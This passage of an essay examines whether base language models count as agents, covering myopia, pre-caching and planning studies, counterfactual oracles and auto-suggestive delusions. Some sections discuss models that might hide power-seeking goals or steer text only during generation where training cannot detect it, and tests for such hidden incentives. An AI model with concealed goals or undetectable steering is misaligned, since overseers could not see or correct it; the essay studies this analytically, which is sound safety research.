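Reinforcement learning gives the opposite result. In the earlier Q-learning example, the estimate for an action rose because the action led to a valuable situation. If the same action leads instead to a situation with a value of zero, the error is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 and the estimate falls. After enough such updates, the system will choose a different action.

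Training responds to one effect of a base model's outputs, which is the loss. If the trainers reversed the loss, so that it fell when the true token got a low probability, retraining would produce a very different model. By the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, the output then counts as a decision and a low loss as its objective. They similarly class the "critic" in some reinforcement learning systems, which predicts how much reward an action will bring, as an agent whose objective is accurate prediction. In this thin sense, a base model with its training process is an agent, and so is AlexNet. A defender of premise 3 has to add that a system must be organised to affect something besides its own score. This addition seems fair, since nothing the model reads later depends on the score, but the premise as stated does not contain it.

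In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objects to counting a system together with the process that made it, pointing out that most readers think of agents as physical systems. Some theories of what exists treat a thermostat and its design history as a single physical object, but he suspects that most readers would find this very strange. A co-author of the paper, replying to another commenter, distinguishes "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, from systems that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. A spinal reflex inherits its agency, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world.

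The test above rightly holds the training text fixed, which excludes any agency a base model might inherit from the people who wrote that text. If polite letters stopped winning concessions, negotiators would write different letters, and a model trained on those would have a different policy. But the letters would have changed because of the effects of the negotiators' words, and the definition concerns the effects of the system's own actions.

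After training, a base model fails as the thermostat does if nobody tells it about the change. If a program starts sending real ferries to whatever place the model's sentences mention, the model still gives "dock" a probability of 0.40 after "The ferry left the". But the mouse also needed a way to find out, and people can learn of a change by being told. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues observe in *Agency from a causal perspective* that prompts can teach language models some things too. Suppose the prompt is a log in which a harbour master writes that a ferry will go wherever the next line mentions and that the dock is on fire. The probability of "dock" would presumably fall. If an arsonist had written the log, the probability might rise. The outputs adapt to consequences, but in the way the supposed writer would want, so it is hard to say whose adaptation this is.

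MacDermott and colleagues hold that agency requires a choice between options, influence on the world and adaptation. Each of these comes in degrees, so they would not insist on a yes or a no. A human has more agency than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. They also hold that agency depends on which variables one considers. A man whose garden sprinkler has broken has no agency over his lawn, though he can still walk around the garden. By the same reasoning, the disconnected pilot has no agency over the flight shown on the windscreen but is still an agent.

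### A duplicate without a history

Davidson himself raised a well-known problem for theories that rely on a thing's history. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and destroys a man standing there, while by coincidence it turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house, greets his friends and sits down to write. Davidson thought that the copy would have no thoughts at first, because it had never encountered the things its words seem to be about. Many readers think instead that the copy acts if it picks up a cup in order to drink, and so its history cannot matter to whether it acts.

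The objection also applies to machines. If a network's random initial weights happened to be exactly those of DQN, the Atari player, after training, the network would play just as well, yet on Butlin's account DQN acts and the copy does not. Similarly, if reinforcement learning happened to produce exactly the weights of some base model, one network might be an agent and the other not, even though the two were identical. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* objects on similar grounds to inferring agency from the name of a training method, and warns that a model with pretraining alone could still seek power.

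One reply is to accept the odd result. Butlin builds on the idea that a thing's origins can set its standards of success. A stone that happens to look like a fuel gauge is never wrong about the fuel level, because nothing gave it the function of showing that level. Likewise, the accidental DQN cannot fail at its game. The result stops applying to the copy of the man fairly soon, because once it has burned its fingers on a kettle and learned to be careful, it has a history of its own. A frozen network gains no comparable history, except within a single context.

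The distinction between proper and inherited agency gives better answers about the two copies. A copy of a proper agent acts from its first moment, because it would adapt as soon as it learned that its actions had different effects. The accidental DQN does not act, because it cannot adapt and had no training process from which it could have inherited agency. On this view, a system's history matters only if the system itself cannot adapt.

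Premise 4 can also be defended in a weaker form, as a claim about evidence. In practice, lightning does not produce people, and random numbers do not produce working game players. When a network is organised to achieve something, training is almost always the reason, so knowing how a network was trained is a good guide to what it does. This version does not require two identical networks to differ, but it makes the conclusion only probable. A base model's training gives no direct reason to expect that it is organised to bring anything about in the world, but examining its weights or behaviour could show that it is.

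### The verdicts side by side

Only two of the accounts below, Butlin's and that of Kenton and colleagues, reject a base model because of how it learned.

| Account | Influence on its own inputs required? | Base model in training | Base model in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No | Acts only if it has wants and beliefs that cause its output | The same, but a random draw picks the token |
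| Barandiaran and Almendros | Yes, now | Does not act | Does not act, but partly meets one condition of three |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Yes, now and over its lifetime | Does not act | Does not act, though the context is a short history |
| Butlin | Yes, while learning | Does not act | Does not act (2022); borderline (2024) |
| Dennett | No | Acts in a weak sense, as a predictor | The same |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, but it must influence some outcome | With its training process, an agent only with respect to its loss | Does not adapt on its own; may adapt if the prompt describes the change |

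## Whether training on fixed text rewards influencing later text

As the test by Kenton and colleagues showed, a base model trained on fixed text ends up with the same weights whatever effects its outputs have, so training cannot reward it for changing what it reads later. Training can still reward it for taking later text into account. Writers on AI safety have used "myopia" both for not influencing later text and for not taking it into account.

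*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post, distinguishes three properties that are called myopia. A model with cognitive myopia does not consider the future at all. A model with value myopia may consider the future, but only to make its next prediction more accurate. A consequence-blind model produces its outputs without regard to what they will cause. According to the post, pretraining favours only consequence-blindness.

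Cognitive myopia would raise the loss, because looking ahead can improve the prediction of the next token, as Butlin allowed. For example, a good way to predict the next move in the record of a chess game between strong players is to work out how the opponent could reply to each candidate move.

Pretraining adjusts the calculations at each position partly for their use at later positions, so it does not favour value myopia. A network may therefore predict an easy word slightly less accurately if this helps it predict a hard word later.

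Pretraining is consequence-blind because its text is fixed, but this doesn't limit what the model can predict. A consequence-blind model trained on many letters by swindlers can assign a high probability to a swindler's next lie.

### Why steering towards easy text does not pay

Training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for favouring words that lead to more predictable continuations. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld showed why in the comments on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, using a simplified training setup. Each training example has three parts, x, z₁ and z₂. The model predicts z₁ from x, then predicts z₂ from x and the true z₁.

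For example, suppose that z₁ is 0 in half the examples and 1 in the other half, and that x does not help predict which. After a 0, z₂ always has the same value. After a 1, it is equally likely to have any of eight values. A model that predicts the true frequencies has a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.693 on z₁. Its loss on z₂ is zero after a 0 and −log(1/8) = 2.079 after a 1, for an average of 1.040. Its average total loss is therefore 1.733.

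Now suppose the model gives z₁ = 0 a probability of 0.9 to steer towards the easy case. Its loss on z₁ is 0.105 when the file has a 0 and 2.303 when the file has a 1, or 1.204 on average. Its loss on z₂ is still 1.040, because half the examples still have z₁ = 1 and the trainer supplies the true z₁ before the model predicts z₂. The total rises to 2.244.

The result would be different if the model's own output decided which case came next. Suppose the trainer still scored the prediction of z₁ against the file, but then sampled a z₁ from the model's probabilities and took z₂ from an example with that z₁. The steering model would then get the hard case only a tenth of the time.

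| Source of the z₁ that precedes z₂ | Model | Loss on z₁ | Loss on z₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file | Honest | 0.693 | 1.040 | 1.733 |
| The file | Steering | 1.204 | 1.040 | 2.244 |
| The model's own draw | Honest | 0.693 | 1.040 | 1.733 |
| The model's own draw | Steering | 1.204 | 0.208 | 1.412 |

Steering later text lowers the loss only in the last row. Even in that case, the model would learn to steer only if the training updates accounted for how the sampled text affects the later loss.

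In Oesterheld's model, a network can prepare for later predictions in f, the component that interprets x. Another component, g₁, uses f's result to predict z₁, and a third, g₂, uses the same result together with z₁ to predict z₂. Oesterheld's example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If x is 10, then z₁ is the tenth number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. Suppose g₂ is too small to work out 89 from scratch but could add 34 to 55 if given the 34. Training would not reward g₁ for hiding the 34 in the decimals of its output, as in 55.0000000000034. In training g₂ receives the plain 55 from the file, so the hidden digits never reach it, and they make the prediction of z₁ slightly wrong.

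The component f, by contrast, can pass the 34 directly to g₂, because training adjusts f for both predictions. If f has limited capacity, it may trade some accuracy on z₁ for accuracy on z₂. So f does not have value myopia, but its training never rewards it for changing z₁.

### Early work for later positions

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, later positions use the intermediate results of earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. So the calculations at early positions are in the same situation as f. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways those results could become useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will help predict later tokens, even though it does not help predict the next one. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the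 network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same results happen to be useful again.

The two differ in the training signal that produces them. Let θᵢ stand for the weights as the network uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The slope of the total loss ℓ is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇_θᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at each position, while those with j > i adjust earlier calculations to improve later predictions. Only the j > i terms can produce deliberate pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained some networks as usual and others without these terms, a method they call myopic training. If the myopically trained networks predict just as well, breadcrumbs are enough to explain how earlier calculations help later predictions.

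They first built a task that is hard without pre-caching. At each position the network reads a random number x. Usually it only has to return x, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can do this well if it computes the sine for each number on arrival, in case it needs the value later. With p at 0.01, there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. The ordinary networks learned to compute the sines anyway and had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the networks with myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

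The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. A network with 124 million weights and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. The typical probability it assigned to the true token was therefore about 3.8% after normal training and 3.3% after myopic training. A network that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. However, the gap grew with size when Wu and colleagues further trained Pythia, a family of open research models with up to 2.8 billion weights. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a similar trend in four pairs of networks from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, but it gives no figures and calls the experiments informal.

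In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a far larger gap when they trained tiny networks on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the networks typically gave the true token a probability of about 8.0% and 3.7%, respectively. The networks learned parts of speech and sentence structure about equally well either way, so the difference must come from something beyond simple syntax. The gap may be larger partly because Rofin and colleagues stopped later losses from training the weights that prepare earlier results for attention, which Wu and colleagues still allowed.

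Researchers can often guess later tokens from a network's internal state, which could be a sign that the network prepares for them. Rofin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, by looking at features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a piece of code. The features that mattered most for later predictions, relative to the next one, contributed less than other features to guesses about tokens up to five places ahead. This favours breadcrumbs (information computed for the next token that also happens to help with later ones), at least as an explanation of why such guesses succeed.

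### Planning inside the network

Planning is a stronger claim than pre-caching, because a model that plans also chooses the steps that lead to a goal. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, using an example from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model must complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that improvises would write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, while one that plans would choose "rabbit" before starting the line and then choose words that lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found the word "rabbit" active in the network at the start of the line, and when they altered it, both the rhyme and the words before it changed.

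A network may contain information that it never uses, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a planning site only if swapping the internal state there changes the outcome. The experimenter replaces the state at that position with one from a run that was heading for another rhyme, and checks whether the output switches to that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add that the planned word must also shape the text before it. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it. The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it chose the article. When they switched such features off, the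 models chose "an" less reliably. When they made the features five times stronger, models that had failed did much better.

Longer plans were rare. Hanna and Ameisen pushed the models towards a new rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, and the larger ones switched to it in up to about 40% of cases. But the words in between did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning for rhymes in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights. Its definition of planning also requires the intermediate words to make the goal more likely, so the two studies probably disagree because they measured this differently.

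Many of the models studied have had post-training, so pretraining may not explain all of their planning. Even if it did, the planning would be evidence against cognitive myopia but not against consequence-blindness, because expecting a later word like "accountant" lowers the loss on the "an" before it. Similarly, poets choose their words with the rhyme in mind, so an accurate forecast of a poet's next word will favour words that lead to a rhyme. A model would show steering only if it favoured such words more than poets do, and did so because they make the rest of the line easier to predict.

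Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, which kept Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks from learning to plan, may limit planning here too. If a model wrongly favours "a" in training, its next prediction still follows the "an" in the training text. Training would reward planning more if the model had to continue from its own mistakes.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

A base model's training is consequence-blind because the text it predicts has already been written. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to get the same protection for questions about the future. An oracle is a machine that only answers questions. If its reward depends on whether its answers come true, it has a reason to give answers that make themselves true, and the counterfactual design avoids this.

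1. The oracle writes down its answer.
2. A random device occasionally triggers an "erasure event", in which nobody sees the answer.
3. After an erasure, the operators wait for the real outcome and reward the oracle for accuracy.
4. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle gets no reward for it, right or wrong.

Suppose an oracle is asked how many passengers will take Saturday's ferry, and one time in a hundred its answer is erased before anyone reads it. The passenger count can affect the reward only if the answer is erased, so the best answer is the expected number of passengers given an erasure. The causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) has no arrow leading to the reward from the world in which people read the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world.

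The scheme works only for outcomes that the operators can check after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must try the treatment when the oracle's answer is hidden. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might adjust its forecast to account for people reading the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the machine uses for planning, so no real answer has to be thrown away.

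In these terms, every prediction in classical pretraining happens under erasure, since no output reaches the file. Text from earlier models in the file would be a leak much like the second oracle. Erasure offers limited protection because it assumes a machine that pursues reward and removes only one way of earning it. A machine that also had another goal could still pursue that goal through the answers that people read.

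### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

One way to look for unwanted aims of this kind is to give a system the chance to improve its own future by accepting a worse result now. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) does this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, the system plays each round against its own choice from the round before.

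The following payoffs are invented, but they have the right structure. Cooperating costs 1 point now and brings 3 points in the next round. If cₜ is 1 for cooperation in round t and 0 for defection, the reward is

rₜ = 3cₜ₋₁ − cₜ

A system that always cooperates earns 2 points a round, and one that always defects earns nothing. But in any single round the previous choice is already fixed, so defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating. A system supposed to maximise only its current reward passes the test if it consistently defects and fails if it cooperates, because cooperating means it has responded to an incentive its designers meant to exclude.

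Some systems failed the test. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up post from 2023, mentions an earlier finding that one form of Q-learning could learn to cooperate even with the discount γ at zero, which removes later rewards from its formula. This can happen when the system credits its present choice with the reward from an earlier one. It gets about 2 points a round during a long run of cooperation and about 0 during a long run of defection. If it compares those averages, cooperation looks better, although defecting would have earned more points in every round.

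Meta-learning could also produce failures. In this method, an outer process compares several learners and keeps the settings or weights of the most successful. A learner that improves its own future rounds scores higher overall, so the outer process may select it even if the inner training ignores later rewards. Developers of base models also compare training runs and keep the best, but as long as they compare them on fixed text, no run can improve its score by changing the text. Q-learning's failure does not carry over to pretraining either, because pretraining text, unlike the game, does not respond to the system's choices.

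The 2023 post proposes giving the test to language models but reports no results. The main difficulty is giving a pretrained model the goal of maximising its current reward. The experimenter could describe the game and the goal in a prompt, or train the model further with reinforcement learning that rewards only the current round. According to the post, cooperation after such training would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign. But some reinforcement learning methods fail the test even without a pretrained model, so the experimenter would first have to show that a network trained from scratch with the same method learns to defect.

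Prompting has a different problem, since a model may cooperate because people do. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, found that two models, Solar and Mistral, shared the human preference for cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and that the size of the stakes affected them much as it affects people. A base model that continues a description of the game with "cooperate" may only be accurately predicting what a human player would do. To meet this objection, a comment on the proposal suggests writing the game in an invented language so far from the training text that simple imitation would not help. It would still be hard to show that the model had understood the game rather than carried over a habit from similar ones.

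The wording of a prompt can also have unexpected effects. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models the same record of past play in seven games, then told them either that this was the last round or that another would almost certainly follow. The prospect of another round made cooperation more likely in some games and model versions, and less likely in others. A single prompted result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model cares about its future.

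### What a consequence-blind objective leaves open

Even if training doesn't reward a model for influencing later text, it can still produce a model that does so. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list very different things that an accurate predictor might be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy or one that hides a wish for power. They argue that we cannot tell what a model will do on text unlike its training data if we know only that it was trained on prediction.

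In Oesterheld's example, a network that steers on the training examples has an extra loss of 0.511, which gradient descent will tend to correct. But suppose another network gives honest probabilities on every passage in the file and steers only in contexts that arise during generation. Its training loss is 1.733, the same as the honest network's, so training on the file neither rewards the steering nor removes it.

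One reply is that it would be strange for training to produce such a network. The network would need a way to tell generated text from training text and a goal that never helped it in training, and both would use up capacity that could have gone into better predictions. Hubinger and colleagues similarly think that accurate prediction is the easiest aim to get a network to adopt because it is simple, though they do not treat success as guaranteed.

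Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to state the reply mathematically. They defend a predictor of their own design rather than ordinary pretraining, which they think plausibly teaches a model to imitate human drives. Their predictor learns from statements labelled to separate "someone claimed this" from "this is true". They require its training to be consequence-invariant, which roughly means that if two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them must not change how training proceeds.

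They illustrate the corresponding property of a finished predictor, invariance, with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast affects the direction. An invariant predictor must treat up and down as mirror images, so it cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would then have to push it equally towards −5. It could still hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image, so invariance does not rule out all steering.

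Their main theorem limits the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training responds to the harm, so only an accidental link between danger and accuracy could raise it.

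Nobody has measured either number for a real model, and the theorem assumes a limit on C without proving one. Research on planning gives some reason to worry about C, since larger networks seem to learn to plan because planning lowers the loss. A network that can work out how a character would reach a goal already has much of what it needs to pursue one itself, though this ability alone does not give it a goal. The theorem also covers only harms that take many coordinated errors. It would not cover a base model that slightly favoured easily predicted text during generation, which might harm nobody, but this bias would be evidence that the model is organised to affect its own later input.

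## Reading an action as evidence and choosing it

When a base model generates text, some of the words in its context are its own, but it infers the same things from them as it would from anyone else's. Those inferences can be wrong because a randomly drawn word, unlike one that somebody chose knowingly, is not evidence of what the writer knew.

### Seeing and doing

The "do" in earlier formulas comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it to distinguish two easily confused probabilities. P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which x happened to occur. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone intervenes to make x occur, regardless of its usual causes.

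Suppose storms hit a harbour on 10% of days. The harbour master raises a red flag on 90% of the stormy days and, by mistake, on 5% of the calm ones. The flag then flies on 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5% of days, and a sailor who sees it should put the chance of a storm, P(storm | flag), at 0.09 / 0.135, or about 67%. If a child raises the flag for fun, the chance of a storm, P(storm | do(flag)), is still 10%.

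To calculate the second number, we write the joint probability as the product of each variable's probability given its causes. Here that is P(storm) × P(flag | storm). The child's intervention deletes the factor P(flag | storm), because the weather no longer affects the flag. The flag still has its effects, so if ferry captains stay in port whenever it flies, the child keeps them in port too. This method requires knowing what causes what, which a table of flags and storms does not show.

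### The trader who knew

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applied this distinction to models that learn from records of an expert and then produce actions themselves. It showed that such a model must treat what it observes as evidence and its own past outputs as interventions. A plain sequence model processes every token in its context the same way, which leads to an error called an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model treats its own outputs as evidence about hidden facts, as if someone better informed had produced them.

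*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the error with a stock trader. A stock is equally likely to rise or fall. The trader knows which will happen, perhaps from a private source, so she buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A model learns from records that show her trades and results but not what she knew.

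The model forecasts these records as well as anyone could without her information. It gives "buy" and "sell" a probability of 0.5 each, and once it has read that she bought, it correctly predicts a profit:

P(profit | buy) = P(profit | rise, buy) × P(rise | buy) + P(profit | fall, buy) × P(fall | buy) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Now the model trades by itself. A random draw picks "buy", with no connection to what the stock is about to do, so the chance of a rise is still 0.5:

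P(profit | do(buy)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

But the context contains the word "buy", just as the records did, so the model predicts a profit with certainty. It would have made the same prediction if the word had been "sell".

The general rule has the same form. Let s be the hidden state, a the action and o the result that follows. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

Someone else's action: P(s | a, o) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

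One's own action: P(s | do(a), o) ∝ P(s) × P(o | s, a)

The second line lacks P(a | s), the probability that the expert would take this action in that state. A system can therefore learn about the hidden state from the results of its own actions, but not from having taken them. If the context already reveals the hidden state, as when the records include the trader's private information, the two readings agree and the problem disappears.

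More records of the same kind would not help, because the right prediction depends on whether the trades move the price, and the records don't show that. A second trader might have no private information but so much money that the price rises when she buys and falls when she sells. If she buys half the time, her records look exactly like the first trader's. Yet a model trading with her money would always make a profit, while a model in the first trader's place would make one only half the time.

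This matters for premise 4, that training fixes what a system is organised to do. Better recordings could reduce the trainee pilot's exposure bias, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion persists no matter how much data the model has or how powerful it is. So training without feedback can leave a gap that more training of the same kind doesn't close.

They also describe training that would close it, which they call counterfactual teaching:

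1. The model gives probabilities for the expert's next action.
2. The program draws an action from those probabilities, and the task continues from there.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden state, reveals what she would have done, and the trainer scores the model on that.

Teacher forcing differs at the second step because the text always continues from the expert's action. A fixed file cannot show how the text would continue from the model's action instead. If the model draws "sell" where the file has "buy", the file does not contain what would have followed "sell".

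### When the reading is correct

A model is sometimes right to read its own words as evidence. Suppose a base model is writing a story about the trader and has just sampled "she bought". The stock's hidden state is now part of the story, so nothing outside the text can contradict a profit in the next sentence. To match the stories it learned from, the model has to treat each word it has sampled as evidence about the rest of the story.

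The story resembles the second trader's case because writing the word helps determine the fact. The error arises when a market or the contents of a real document have already determined the fact, and the draw had no connection to it.

In an example from Douglas and colleagues, someone asks a language model who wrote a research paper. The model assigns probability to several names, and sampling happens to pick "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper. In the training text, people who made such statements had usually seen the paper, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

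Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 20 equally likely authors, and that people who name an author are right 95% of the time. Before the draw, the model gives Maxwell a probability of 0.05. If it draws Maxwell's name and then treats it as an informed writer's statement, the probability rises to 0.95. It should stay at 0.05, because the draw had nothing to do with who wrote the paper.

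The size of the error depends on the rest of the context. If the user has pasted in the paper's title page, the model will hardly ever write "Maxwell". When the context gives little information, the result can be absurd. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, agrees when the customer says it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks.

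### How the error builds up

Over many steps, a system can become more confident in a bad choice just by repeating it. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with five slot machines. One machine, chosen at random, pays out 75% of the time, and the other four each pay out 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has to choose without knowing which machine is best.

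Suppose the imitator starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the loss counts against the machine, and the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 0.20 to

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 0.08

If it treats its choice as evidence, the choice counts in the machine's favour, because an expert is six times as likely to play a machine when it is the best one. This outweighs the loss, which is only three times as likely on a bad machine, and the probability rises to

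(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

Every loss on machine 3 makes the imitator more confident that machine 3 is the best. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. The imitator that read its choices as evidence settled on the best machine in one run and on bad machines in the other two. In one of those two, it played the same bad machine for the last 18 rounds and won four times. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried more machines early and mostly played the best one by the end of each run.

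### Expecting a worse player to take over

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure in which the hidden fact is who will make the later moves. In their three-cards game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Any sequence that opens with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses.

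A model learns from players who choose at random. To make it play for a win, an engineer puts a token meaning "this game was won" at the start of the context and samples the moves that follow. A random player who opens with a diamond has a 1/4 chance of adding two more, so

P(diamond first and win) = 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

P(heart first and win) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

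The forecast is correct, since two thirds of the random players who win opened with a heart, but it is a poor way to choose a move. Every winner who opened with a diamond also played two more, so if the model opens with a diamond, it will complete the set and win. The probability of 1/3 reflects how a random player would play the later rounds, not how the model would. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It makes a model too cautious, because the model avoids plans that need several good moves in a row.

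Retraining the model on its own games gradually removes the mismatch. We can repeat the calculation above using the model's games instead of the random players'.

| Games the model learned from | P(diamond first) when conditioned on a win | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Its own, first round | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Its own, second round | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Its own, third round | 4/5 | 9/10 |

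The odds of opening with a diamond double each time the process is repeated, because that opening wins twice as often as a heart in the model's own games. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to optimal play in any finite game whose only result is a win or loss at the end, provided the original players sometimes tried every move.

Retraining also corrects the stock trader's delusion. In records of the model's own trades, half the purchases lose money, so P(profit | buy) is 0.5 and reading "buy" as evidence gives the right answer. The records must include the market's real responses, because training on stories of profitable trades that the model generated would reinforce its error.

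### Two experiments with games

Douglas and colleagues tested both cures on small networks. For the delusion, they built a padlock with 15 on-off switches that opens when all of them match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, while the last five change. The experts in the training games know the whole code and flip only the switches that are wrong, so they need at most 15 moves. The model can learn the first ten digits but cannot know the last five.

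After training on the experts' games, the model predicted that the lock would open once the model had flipped the last switches, because the lock had always opened for the experts. Douglas and colleagues measured this overconfidence by comparing the model's predictions of success with the true chances, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They then trained the model further on its own games, marking those in which it never found the code as failures.

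| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts' games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not given | 0.05% |

For scale, a model that was certain of an event whose true chance was one in four would score log 4, or 1.386. Retraining removed most of the error but hardly improved the model's play. One reason may be that a player who flips each of the five unknown switches at most once, as an expert would, tries no more than six of the 32 possible combinations. Such a player opens at most 19% of locks. To do better, the model would have had to search in a way that no expert needed to. The experiment shows that feedback corrected the model's expectations about its own moves, but it gives little evidence that this helped the model reach a goal.

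To study predictor-policy incoherence, the researchers used tic-tac-toe. They trained a network with 2.68 million weights on all 255,168 possible games, each labelled with its result. They then conditioned it on winning, had it play 10,000 games as first player against an opponent who moved at random, trained it further on those games, and repeated the process once. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The model's average score as first player rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round of extra training and 0.83 after the second. Without being conditioned on winning, the original model scored 0.57. The score as second player rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although the extra training included no games in which the model moved second.

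In theory, the model's ordinary predictions and its predictions conditioned on winning should eventually become the same. In the experiment, when the model played first, the divergence between them went from 4.48 to 4.05 and back up to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues note that the theory predicts a decline only in the limit, so two rounds cannot refute it. But the better scores could also come from training on stronger games, and the divergence, the one measurement that might have shown incoherence declining, did not fall overall.

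### Signs of the error in larger models

Both experiments used tiny models and artificial data, and Douglas and colleagues left full-size language models to later work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined parts of the problem in larger models, most of them post-trained.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of learning from an expert with hidden information. Kim and colleagues had a reasoning model with 7 billion weights answer mathematics problems, sometimes with a correct solution in its context. With the solution in view, the model wrote much shorter answers and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 9 times per answer instead of 183. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other, without the solutions in context.

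A copy of the model trained on answers written without help scored 51% on a 2024 competition test, close to the 55% scored before training. A second copy, trained on answers written with the solution in view, scored 20%. It had learned to write like someone who already knows the answer. But its training answers were also about six times shorter, so learning to stop early may explain some of the drop.

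*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that a learner without the teacher's hidden information can at best match an average over everything the teacher might have known. In the same way, the stock trader's records teach the model to buy half the time. This average fairly expresses uncertainty before an action is drawn, and the unwarranted confidence comes afterwards, when the model reads the drawn action as evidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such training, reports relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length. It attributes these losses to the kind of information the teacher has rather than to the method itself, since some kinds also help the learner.

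In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied what a model infers from its own answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or hidden. In some trials it also received advice, supposedly from another model. Overall, it changed its answer 13% of the time when the first answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. Even without advice, seeing the answer made it overconfident by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while hiding the answer left its confidence almost perfectly accurate. This looks like an auto-suggestive delusion, because the model's own answer contained no new information about the city.

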